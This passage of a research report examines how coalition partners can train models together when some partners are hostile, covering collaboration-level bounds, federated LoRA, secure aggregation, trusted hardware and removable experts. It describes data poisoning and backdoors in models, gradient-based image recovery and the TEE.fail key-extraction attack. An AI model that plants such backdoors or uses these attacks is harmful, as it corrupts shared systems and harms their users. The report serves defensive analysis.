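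In a coalition of three with one hostile member, the lowest possible $\kappa$ is 1, which gives a best collaboration level of 0.37 when each member has 20 measurements. The proven value for a median of three is 12, which lowers the best level to 0.06, so a country that relied on that guarantee would hardly collaborate at all.

A party can estimate its own sampling error, but hostile partners can distort its estimate of how much the honest partners differ. It also has to guess how many partners are hostile. It could instead train at several levels of collaboration and compare the results on held-out data. That is difficult for a party with 20 examples, the kind that most needs help. The comparison would also miss a backdoor.

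### When a classifier should train alone

Allouah and colleagues also analyse models that sort inputs into two classes. After enough training, a party's expected loss exceeds that of the best model for its own data by, with high probability, at most

$$c\,\kappa G^2L^2 + 2L\Phi_i + 4\beta\sqrt{\frac{\left(1-L+\frac{L}{n-f}\right)^2}{m}+\frac{L^2}{m(n-f)}}.$$

The first term is again the harm from hostile partners, where $G^2$ bounds the disagreement between honest gradients and $c$ depends on the shape of the loss. In the second term, $\Phi_i$ bounds how much any candidate model's loss can differ between the party's own conditions and the combined conditions of the honest partners. The last term is the error from limited data, and $\beta$ grows with the complexity of the model.

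If constants are ignored and there are many partners, the best level is approximately

$$L^* \approx \frac{\sqrt{D/m}-\Phi_i}{(f/n)\,G^2},$$

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. $D$ measures the complexity of the model. For a simple linear classifier, it is roughly the number of adjustable parameters.

A party should therefore train alone when $\Phi_i$ is greater than $\sqrt{D/m}$. With a complexity of 10, this threshold is 0.1 for 1,000 examples and 0.01 for 100,000. If the difference between a party and its partners is 0.05, the partners can help a party with 1,000 examples but not one with 100,000. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out constants.

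The threshold does not depend on the number of hostile partners, so training alone can be best even when every partner is honest. Verma and colleagues' rule does not account for this because it counts correct examples. Kish's recordings may all be new and correctly labelled and still make the American model worse on American roads.

Below the threshold, the best level of collaboration depends on how many partners are hostile. If none are, full collaboration is best by the formula. In the case with 1,000 examples and a $G^2$ of 1, the best level is 0.5 if a tenth of the partners are hostile and 0.25 if a fifth are.

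The formula is much less useful for large neural networks. When $D$ is as large as the number of examples, the threshold is 1. The theorem assumes losses between 0 and 1, so no difference between partners can exceed that threshold, and training alone would never be the better choice under the formula. The theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have, and a limit on gradient disagreement that holds for all parameter values. Only experiments can show whether neural networks follow the same pattern.

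### Experiments with up to nine attackers among twenty

Allouah and colleagues first tested their formula for averages on 600 simulated parties, using the same variances and 20 measurements each. The hostile parties reversed the sign of what they sent, and the honest ones used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by a trimmed mean. With 150 hostile parties, the best level of collaboration reduced the error by 50% compared with working alone, close to the 49% the formula predicts. With 100, the best level rose as the measurements became noisier but never reached 1, and the formula caps it at 0.8 in this case.

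They then trained classifiers with 20 parties, using logistic regression to detect phishing and a small neural network to read handwritten digits. They gave each party its own mix of classes and tested its model on data with the same mix. With three or six attackers and little data per party, an intermediate level of collaboration gave the highest accuracy on the digits. The same happened on the phishing data with three attackers.

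With nine attackers among 20 parties, accuracy under full collaboration fell below 50%, even though the attackers were a minority and the parties used a leading robust rule. On a task with two classes, such as phishing detection, random guessing would do better. The formula for averages also suggests very little collaboration here, since the best level is at most 0.18 even if all the honest data come from the same source.

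The amount of local data affected which option was best, as the theory predicts. On the phishing data, the more examples each party had, the fewer attackers it took to make training alone better than full collaboration.

These experiments support the general pattern, but a real coalition couldn't copy its collaboration level from them. The tasks were small, and Allouah and colleagues plotted accuracy at every level instead of making the parties choose one in advance. Almost all the tests used the same simple attack, in which hostile parties reverse their gradients. The researchers tried a second attack on the phishing data, but neither was designed to plant a backdoor.

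### When honest partners have the same kind of data

Konstantinov and colleagues prove that honest parties can gain from federation despite malicious members, but their theorem assumes that all honest data come from one distribution. The collapse with nine attackers therefore does not necessarily contradict it.

With that assumption, the two results agree. In the formula for averages, $d_i$ and $\Delta$ are zero, so the best level of collaboration is $1/(1+\kappa)$, however much data each party has. With two hostile partners among ten, it is 0.75. Some collaboration always gives a lower error limit than working alone. With the best possible robust rule, full collaboration also gives a lower limit than working alone if fewer than a third of the partners are hostile. A coalition of three with one hostile member is exactly at that one-third threshold.

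When honest partners face different conditions, collaboration becomes less useful as each party gathers more data. Each party's own estimate keeps improving, but the error from its partners' conditions does not shrink, so the best level of collaboration falls towards zero. The US and the UK could therefore gain from a high level for roads that both patrol, while Kish could be right to choose a low one for its coast.

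Noise added for privacy makes honest partners look more different than they are. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) explain that this noise can make it harder for a server to tell honest updates from hostile ones. They prove that a moderate amount can also widen the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Beyond a certain point, more noise narrows the gap again, because attackers can no longer tell whether a particular example was in the training data. However, a model with a small gap can still perform badly on both kinds of data. A party doesn't need to add noise to data that only it uses, so it has a reason to give its own data more weight when privacy protection is strong.

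### Working only with similar partners

A party can work closely with the few partners whose data resemble its own, instead of giving all its partners a low weight. In clustering, the server sorts partners into groups and trains a separate model for each group. *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) uses gradients to choose collaborators during training instead of fixing the groups. This could let a party benefit from a wider range of partners early on, when almost any sensible change improves the model, and from fewer later.

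Smaller groups have more similar data, but a hostile partner that joins one makes up a larger share of it. In the example with ten partners, 20 measurements each and two attackers, the error at the best level was 5.80. If the server instead forms groups of five whose honest members all have the same true average, each group's error limit, again without the factor of 3, depends on how many attackers join it.

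| Attackers in a group of five | Best level | Error at best level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 4.92 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 8.75 |

A group with at most one attacker does better than the undivided federation, but a group with two does much worse. An attacker who wants to harm the US would try to resemble it closely enough to join its group. Clustering is therefore safer if the partners also consider who the members are, for example by starting with allies who already inspect one another's data. In a coalition of three, the choice is simpler because the only smaller group is a pair.

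### Using a partner's model only where its data apply

A party can also choose a different level of collaboration for each kind of input. For example, the system by Verma and colleagues uses a partner's model only for inputs that the partner's training data cover. In their illustration, three partners' training data overlap on a chart of two features, forming five regions: three covered by only one partner each, one shared by partners 1 and 2, and one shared by all three. The system keeps the three original models and adds a combined model for each shared region. For each new input, a selector uses the model for the region that contains it.

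They illustrated this with three sites that had measured an electronic component's properties, such as voltage and current, under different conditions. Each site had learned only part of the true curve, and averaging their models' parameters gave a poor fit. Restricting each model to the conditions its data covered gave a reasonably good fit, as did letting the sites exchange a small part of their data. The demonstration consists of graphs without error values, so it shows how the method works but not how much accuracy it adds.

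The partners can use the restricted models without exchanging training examples. However, Verma and colleagues designed the method for partners with different data, not for hostile ones. If Kish falsely claimed to have data from American roads, the system would combine Kish's model with the American one for those roads. The US could prevent this by drawing the boundaries itself and using only its own model wherever it has enough data.

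*Whom to Trust?* (2025) makes a similar choice for each example. Partners share their models' predictions on a public data set, and each partner's predictions get more weight on the kinds of data it handles well. The paper also reports cases in which partners' data differed so much that training alone beat both federated training and training on all the data in one place. Most existing methods for personalised models also failed to beat training alone. With a public data set, the US could label some of the examples itself and check Kish's predictions against those labels.

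Partners can also collaborate partially by sharing only some layers of a network, as Toso and colleagues do. Their method did much better on photographs and handwriting than a single shared model, but a single model works poorly for very different partners. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a partner would gain over training alone.

### Large language models

Partners who adapt a large language model together usually leave its original parameters unchanged and train a small addition called an adapter. In LoRA, the most common method, the adapter changes a large matrix of parameters by adding the product of two much smaller matrices. In recent experiments, full collaboration on shared adapters often did worse than having each partner train its own.

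In *FLAME*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model for 12 simulated partners, with three partners on each of four language tasks. Training alone gave an average accuracy of about 78.5%. Methods that gave every partner the same adapter scored 4.9 to 17.2 points lower. Earlier methods that gave each partner a personalised adapter scored only 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than training alone, which is less than their variation between runs.

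FLAME improved on training alone by 2.4 points. The server groups partners with similar adapters, then gives each partner an average adapter from the rest of its own group and one from every other group. Each partner also keeps its own adapter, which always contributes to the result. A small network on the partner's computer sets each adapter's weight for every word or part of a word, in effect setting a collaboration level for each one. All 12 partners were honest, though, and the server averaged their adapters without a robust rule.

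Two other methods limit collaboration. *CF-LoRA* (2026) restricts it to partners whose adapters are similar. *What Should Federated LoRA Share?* (2026) has partners train alone briefly, then collaborate only on the layers where they agree. When partners had very different tasks, sharing only those layers reduced communication by 19% with about the same accuracy.

*Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (He, Chen and Feng, 2026) allows for bad partners. Its method, CLAIR, assumes that one of the two small matrices in each adapter is nearly the same for all honest partners. CLAIR compares every pair of partners and excludes any partner that doesn't fit with most of the others. For the remaining partners, it averages out errors that lie outside the common structure but keeps each partner's own variations within it. He, Chen and Feng prove that this beats training alone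 when the benefit of averaging outweighs the harm from errors in estimating the common structure and from the remaining differences between honest partners.

That drawback can cancel almost all of the benefit in a small coalition. In simulations with five partners, two of them bad, CLAIR reduced the average error by 40% when each partner had to estimate a 50-by-50 table of numbers, but by only 1% when the table was 10 by 10. Plain averaging was far worse than training alone in both cases.

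He and colleagues also trained a small language model to continue repeated sequences of letters. Nine partners were honest, and the tenth had trained on a different version of the task. The table gives the honest partners' average accuracy as a percentage.

| Method | Honest partners have the same task | Honest partners have different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 78.27 | 77.77 |
| Averaging all ten | 62.94 | 75.96 |
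| Averaging only the nine honest partners | 79.17 | 76.96 |
| CLAIR | 78.48 | 77.90 |

Excluding the bad partner was enough to make averaging better than training alone when the honest partners had the same task, but averaging was still worse when their tasks differed. A coalition could therefore identify Kish as hostile, expel it, and still have a shared model that works less well for the remaining members than the models they train alone. CLAIR avoided this loss, but its gain over training alone was only 0.13 points.

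The bad partner in this test did not try to avoid detection, so the results show little about a deliberate attack. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) notes that most research on federated language models focuses on performance and efficiency, and that systematic studies of malicious partners are still limited. So far, the evidence that partial collaboration helps against hostile partners comes mainly from much smaller models.

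## Verification, secure environments and removable contributions

A party that collaborates only partly still has to trust its partners on some things, such as whether they trained as agreed. Cryptography and secure hardware can replace part of that trust. They can prove that an update is below a certain size, or that a particular program produced a model, but they can't prove that a picture labelled "truck" shows a truck. Some newer models let the other partners cleanly remove a bad contribution, provided they notice it.

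### What an update reveals

An update can give away the data behind it. Many networks begin with a layer that computes $z = Wx + b$, where $x$ is the input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and $W$ and $b$ are parameters. For a single training example with loss $\ell$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i} = \delta_i,$$

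where $\delta_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes with $z_i$. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives $x_j$, the exact brightness of pixel $j$. If the two gradients are 0.10 and 0.20, the brightness is 0.5. Anyone who receives such an update can repeat the division for every pixel and recover the picture.

Real updates combine many examples, so the division gives a mixture of images. An attacker can still search for a set of images that would have produced the same update. The search gets harder as partners train on more examples between rounds, but Kish might object to an attacker recovering even one image.

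Partners can hide their data by adding random noise to their updates, but the simulated vaccine companies lost much of their accuracy this way. Secure aggregation avoids that loss because its random numbers cancel out. Each pair of partners agrees on a secret number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The table shows this for a single parameter.

| Partner | True value | Secret numbers | Value sent |
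|---|---|---|---|
| US | 1.0 | +40, +25 | 66.0 |
| UK | 1.1 | −40, +7 | −31.9 |
| Kish | 3.0 | −25, −7 | −29.0 |
| Total | 5.1 | 0 | 5.1 |

The server obtains the correct total but none of the true values. This protects small coalitions less than large ones. With two partners, each can subtract its own value from the total to find the other's. With three, any two can combine their values to find the third's, so Kish would have to trust the US and the UK not to do this.

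Hiding the updates also protects a saboteur. If Kish's true value were −20, it would send −52.0, which looks no more suspicious than −29.0. The average would be about −6, and the server couldn't tell which partner was responsible. The server also can't use a median or trimmed mean, because it has no individual values to compare.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Kish would first publish a commitment, a code that fixes its update without disclosing it. Kish would then prove that the committed update's length (the square root of the sum of its squared values) is at most some limit $B$, and that the same update went into the masked total. The server would reject any contribution without a valid proof.

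With $n$ equally weighted partners, a dishonest partner that stays within the limit $B$ can move the average by at most $2B/n$, which is 2% of $B$ with 100 partners but two thirds of $B$ with three. In the example above, a limit of 3 would stop Kish from sending −20 but not −3, which would bring the average to −0.3 and still reverse the direction of training. A limit of 1.5 would prevent this, but it would also halve Kish's contribution when Kish was honest.

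The proofs add overhead to every round. In a simple design, the partner commits to each parameter separately. A standard commitment takes 32 bytes and a parameter usually takes four, so the commitments are eight times the size of the update. The commitments would total 6.4 megabytes for the small digit-reading network of McMahan and colleagues and 224 gigabytes for a language model with seven billion parameters.

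Proving a limit on a few random sums takes less computation. After the partner commits to its update, the server gives every parameter a random plus or minus sign, and the partner proves that the signed total is small. On average, the square of that total equals the squared length of the update, so a few dozen totals give a reasonable estimate of the length. The limit needs some margin because the estimate is approximate.

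In principle, a partner could prove that it had carried out the whole training procedure correctly. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that checking such a proof typically takes much less computation than repeating the training, but producing the proof is computationally demanding. Other cryptographic methods let partners compute jointly on data that stays secret throughout, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe their overhead in *Styx* as prohibitive for complex functions. Secure hardware is currently more practical for training a large network.

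### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that isolates a program and its data from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. It generally encrypts its memory, so the machine's owner can't simply read what is inside. Remote attestation lets people elsewhere check which program is running there. A coalition could use the two together as follows:

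1. The partners agree on a training program, examine its code and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The host loads the program into the protected area, and the processor calculates the hash of what it has loaded.
3. The program creates an encryption key. The processor signs a statement containing that key and the hash, using a signing key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
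4. Each partner checks the signature and compares the hash with its own.
5. If they match, the partner encrypts its data so that only the program can read them, and sends them.
6. The program trains the model and releases only the output the partners agreed on.

Zhao and colleagues point out that attestation conveys only a hash of the program, so every partner has to verify what the program does before the hash is useful. This is impractical if a contractor supplies the program and keeps its code secret. Such a program could pass attestation and then hide Kish's images in its output.

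Zhao and colleagues' Styx system deals with this by running the training program inside a second layer of software that controls everything the program reads and writes. Partners then need to trust only that layer. Each data set carries its owner's rules on who may use it and what output is allowed, and the layer attaches suitable rules to the finished model as well. In their example, several hospitals jointly train a cancer classifier that none of them can copy. Each hospital can then adapt it with more sensitive records into a version that only that hospital can use. The prototype slowed access to data about as much as HTTPS, the encryption that websites use.

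A hospital can also limit its own share of the training data. A coalition could similarly cap Kish's share. The program would count the examples itself, so Kish could no longer increase its weight by declaring a false total, although it could still pad its data with near-duplicates.

None of this shows that the data are true. In an example from Allen and colleagues, a program fetches a weather report from a particular website. Trusted computing can ensure that the report came from that site, but not that it is accurate. A secure camera could sign each picture to prove where it came from, but Kish could still park a decoy in front of the camera or mislabel the picture.

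### Pooling data where nobody can see them

A coalition could put only the fusion server in a trusted execution environment. The server would inspect each update, apply a robust rule and release only the combined result, so individual updates would be checked but kept secret. But partners who trust the hardware enough for this could send it their training data instead of their updates.

There is a good case for having the attested program train on pooled data. This avoids the damage that averaging does when partners' data differ, as when each simulated agency held a single digit. No partner can corrupt an update, because the program does all the training. The program can also compare partners' data sets directly and discard those that disagree with most of the others, which is hard to do when partners send only models. The US could supply a secret reference set and have the program test Kish's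 recordings against it, without either country seeing the other's data.

Federation still has advantages where a law forbids data from leaving an organisation, or where the only connection is a slow satellite link. Pooling the data doesn't let a person open a suspicious image and correct its label unless the owner agrees to release the image. The finished model can also reveal some of its training data, however secure the training environment was.

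The main technical risk is in the hardware. Zhao and colleagues assume that the protected area can withstand outside tampering, but someone with physical access to the machine may be able to break it. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory. With equipment costing under $1,000, they extracted keys that Intel-based servers use to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key could make an ordinary computer look like a secure one and read the data partners send to it. Less direct attacks infer secrets from a program's timing or its pattern of memory use.

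The server's location therefore matters a great deal. If it were in Kish, the US would have to trust Kish's guards as well as the chip. Using a site that all three countries monitor would reduce this risk. Splitting the work between machines in different countries would also reduce it, but would bring back some of the communication overhead of federation.

### British companies and Ukrainian battlefield data

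In September 2026, Ukraine opened a simpler secure environment to British companies. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that the British Ministry of Defence had partnered with Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training drone software. Ukraine had shared combat data with allies before, but had never let another country use the platform. The platform holds more than five million labelled battlefield frames showing targets such as tanks, artillery and Shahed drones. Most of the frames come from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system.

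Up to a dozen British companies will train and test their own models inside the secure perimeter of Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*, the Ukrainian ministry has ruled out downloading the data or moving it elsewhere. Ukraine also anonymises the data and delays its release to protect soldiers still fighting.

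Ukraine vets companies before they can use its Avengers Labs platform. Ukrainian applicants must not be under sanctions or have owners or managers with ties to Russia, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. British companies must first pass Ukrainian export controls, the trade publication Компьютерное Обозрение reports in *Велика Британія першою серед партнерів долучається до Avengers Labs*. More than 30 Ukrainian companies already use the platform, and three of the resulting products are in use at the front.

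These precautions mostly protect Ukraine. A British company can't lose a copy of the data set or pass it on, and even a spy inside the perimeter would see old positions instead of current ones. If the companies take their trained models home, the models could still reveal something about the images. The perimeter doesn't guarantee the quality of the labels, so the companies depend on Ukraine for that, and for discretion if they bring in valuable software. The public descriptions mention no remote attestation that would let the companies check the environment themselves.

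Ukraine supplies all the battlefield data, each company trains its own model, and nobody combines the results, so the arrangement is not federated learning. In return, Britain offers access to its universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*. Ukraine is guarding against the people who use its data, whereas in the case of Kish the US would be guarding against the country that supplies the data.

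If Britain added its recordings to the platform and both countries trained on all the data, the arrangement would become a form of pooling in a secure environment. Each country would then need a way to check the other's data. The existing platform shows that two states can agree on access rules, which may be the harder part.

### Models with removable parts

Plain federated averaging mixes everyone's contributions. Kish's update in the first round changes the model that the US and the UK start from in the second, so by the end nobody can subtract Kish's influence. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that keeps contributions separate.

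FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a network in which several alternative modules, called experts, sit side by side in each layer. A component called a router chooses which of them process each word or part of a word. If $x$ is the internal representation of that word, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{Top-}k(r(x))} \text{softmax}\big(r(x)_i\big)\, M_i(x), \qquad r(x) = W_r x,$$

where $M_i$ is expert $i$ and $r(x)_i$ is its score. The router picks the $k$ experts with the highest scores, and the softmax function turns those scores into weights. Each expert has its own row in the matrix $W_r$, which describes the kind of text it handles.

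Developers usually train all the experts and the router in a mixture-of-experts model together on all the data. For FlexOlmo, Shi and colleagues first trained a model with seven billion parameters on public text. Each data owner then freezes a copy of this model and trains a new expert alongside it, as well as the new expert's row of the router. The owners don't communicate during this training, but their experts can be combined because each learned to work with the same public model. Deleting an expert and its row later removes that owner's contribution.

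Shi and colleagues simulated seven owners with different kinds of text. They trained each expert on 50 billion tokens and had the router use four experts at a time. The table compares FlexOlmo with the public model and with the ordinary models that the owners each made by training the public model further on their own data.

| Task | Public model | Relevant owner's own model | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
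| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 | 54.3 |

Across all tasks, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model and at most 41.8 for any owner's model. It also beat the best earlier method of merging separately trained models by about 10%. The paper's headline figure is a 41% average improvement over the public model, but average scores in its two main comparisons rose by 30% and 24%.

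An owner's benefit from joining depends on what it wants the model for. The owners of the mathematics, programming and creative writing data each did better in their own field with the model they had trained alone than with the shared one. Joining gave them breadth, but an owner that needs only its speciality would have little reason to join, and it could keep using the public model for everything else.

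A smaller test with four sources compared training on separate and pooled data. FlexOlmo, which keeps the data separate, averaged 47.8. A mixture of experts trained on the pooled data scored 51.5 but needed about twice as much computation. When Shi and colleagues limited it to the same computation as FlexOlmo, it could process only half of the data and scored 46.3. Pooling is therefore better if the partners have enough computing power for the extra training, at least for this design.

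Sharing an expert still exposes some of the owner's data. Shi and colleagues prompted each model with the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and generated ten completions per document. They counted a document as extracted if any of the ten was at least 90% similar to the original. They extracted 1.6% of the documents from the mathematics owner's own model, 0.7% from FlexOlmo, and 0.1% from a public model that was not trained on them. They recommend that owners of sensitive data train with differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit what a model can reveal about any single example.

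### Whether removal undoes poisoning

Shi and colleagues tested removal by deleting the news expert. News writing got worse, while performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. All the experts in their main experiments were honest, so the test only covers an owner withdrawing its data. The design suggests that removing a hostile expert would also work, because the other experts trained without it and can't have learned from it.

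Deleting an expert doesn't always remove all of its influence. FlexOlmo has an optional last step that adjusts the whole router at once, using public text that resembles each owner's data. If Kish's expert is present during this step, it affects how the router treats the other experts, and deleting it later doesn't reverse that. The partners could repeat the step without Kish or skip it, which would lower the average score by about one point. Deletion also can't repair a poisoned public model, which every expert depends on, or any other model already trained on FlexOlmo's answers.

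The router limits how much harm a hostile expert can do before someone removes it. Each owner trains its own row of the router, so Kish could enlarge the numbers in its row to raise its expert's scores and have it chosen for inputs far from the coast. The other partners could limit the size of the numbers in each row, or allow Kish's expert to run only on coastal data.

They would also have to notice the problem. Separate modules make it easier to look for a backdoor, because the coalition can run the same inputs with and without Kish's expert and examine those where the answer changes. Three partners' experts form only eight combinations, including none at all, and the coalition can test them all without retraining. It would also be able to calculate Shapley values from the same tests, with a small fraction of the usual effort.

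Removing poison from an ordinary model is much less reliable. Machine unlearning is meant to erase the influence of particular examples without retraining from scratch. *MUBox* (2025) tested it on image classifiers, assuming that the owners had already identified the poisoned data. The results varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. One method no longer maintained the model's accuracy when the number of mislabelled examples rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

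Owners rarely identify all the poisoned examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that even retraining from scratch then fails, because the remaining poisoned examples plant the trigger again. If Kish had inserted 1,000 poisoned documents and inspectors found 700, the other 300 could still be enough, since 250 were enough in the largest tests on language models. Schoepf and Foster's unlearning method for this situation lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it was based on.

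With a modular model, the coalition can discard all of Kish's examples without knowing which were bad, but it also loses everything the model had learned from Kish's honest recordings of the coast.

### Records, official guidance and politics

A coalition can separate contributions only if it knows who supplied what. A provenance record lists where each data set came from and who has changed it since. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published guidance on this with their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, *AI Data Security*, identifies three main risks: weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and gradual changes in the data that make a model less accurate. It recommends tracking provenance in a signed log that nobody can rewrite, using hashes to detect tampering,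 and authenticating changes with digital signatures.

These measures work well against outsiders. If an enemy altered British recordings on their way to the fusion server, the hashes would no longer match. The measures are much weaker against a partner that lies from the start, because a signature on a false label proves only who signed it. But once someone discovers the error, investigators can use the record to find everything else from the same annotator or camera, and Kish can't deny having supplied the data.

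Coalition partners may find it harder to agree on such measures than to build them. CSET's *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that the main obstacles to using AI in coalitions are political or bureaucratic. The report covers software that helps commanders make decisions and doesn't directly address joint training, but the obstacles it lists would affect both. They include conflicting classification rules, different security standards and distrust of partners. Some allies also want "sovereign AI" because they doubt the reliability of American suppliers and American support.

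Secure hardware would not settle that last concern. Intel and AMD, which make most of the server processors used for this purpose, are American, so Kish would have to trust an American company's signature before it sent any data. Kish might see attestation as another reason to keep its recordings at home, even if the US saw it as a neutral check.

Governments can reduce the bureaucratic obstacles when they want a system enough. CSET reports that security approval can take 18 months on American networks but took one year for NATO's version of Maven, an American decision-support system, with initial approval after six months. That system was for established allies. A coalition that included Kish would also have to decide who could inspect its data, who would guard the server, and who had the authority to remove a partner's contribution.
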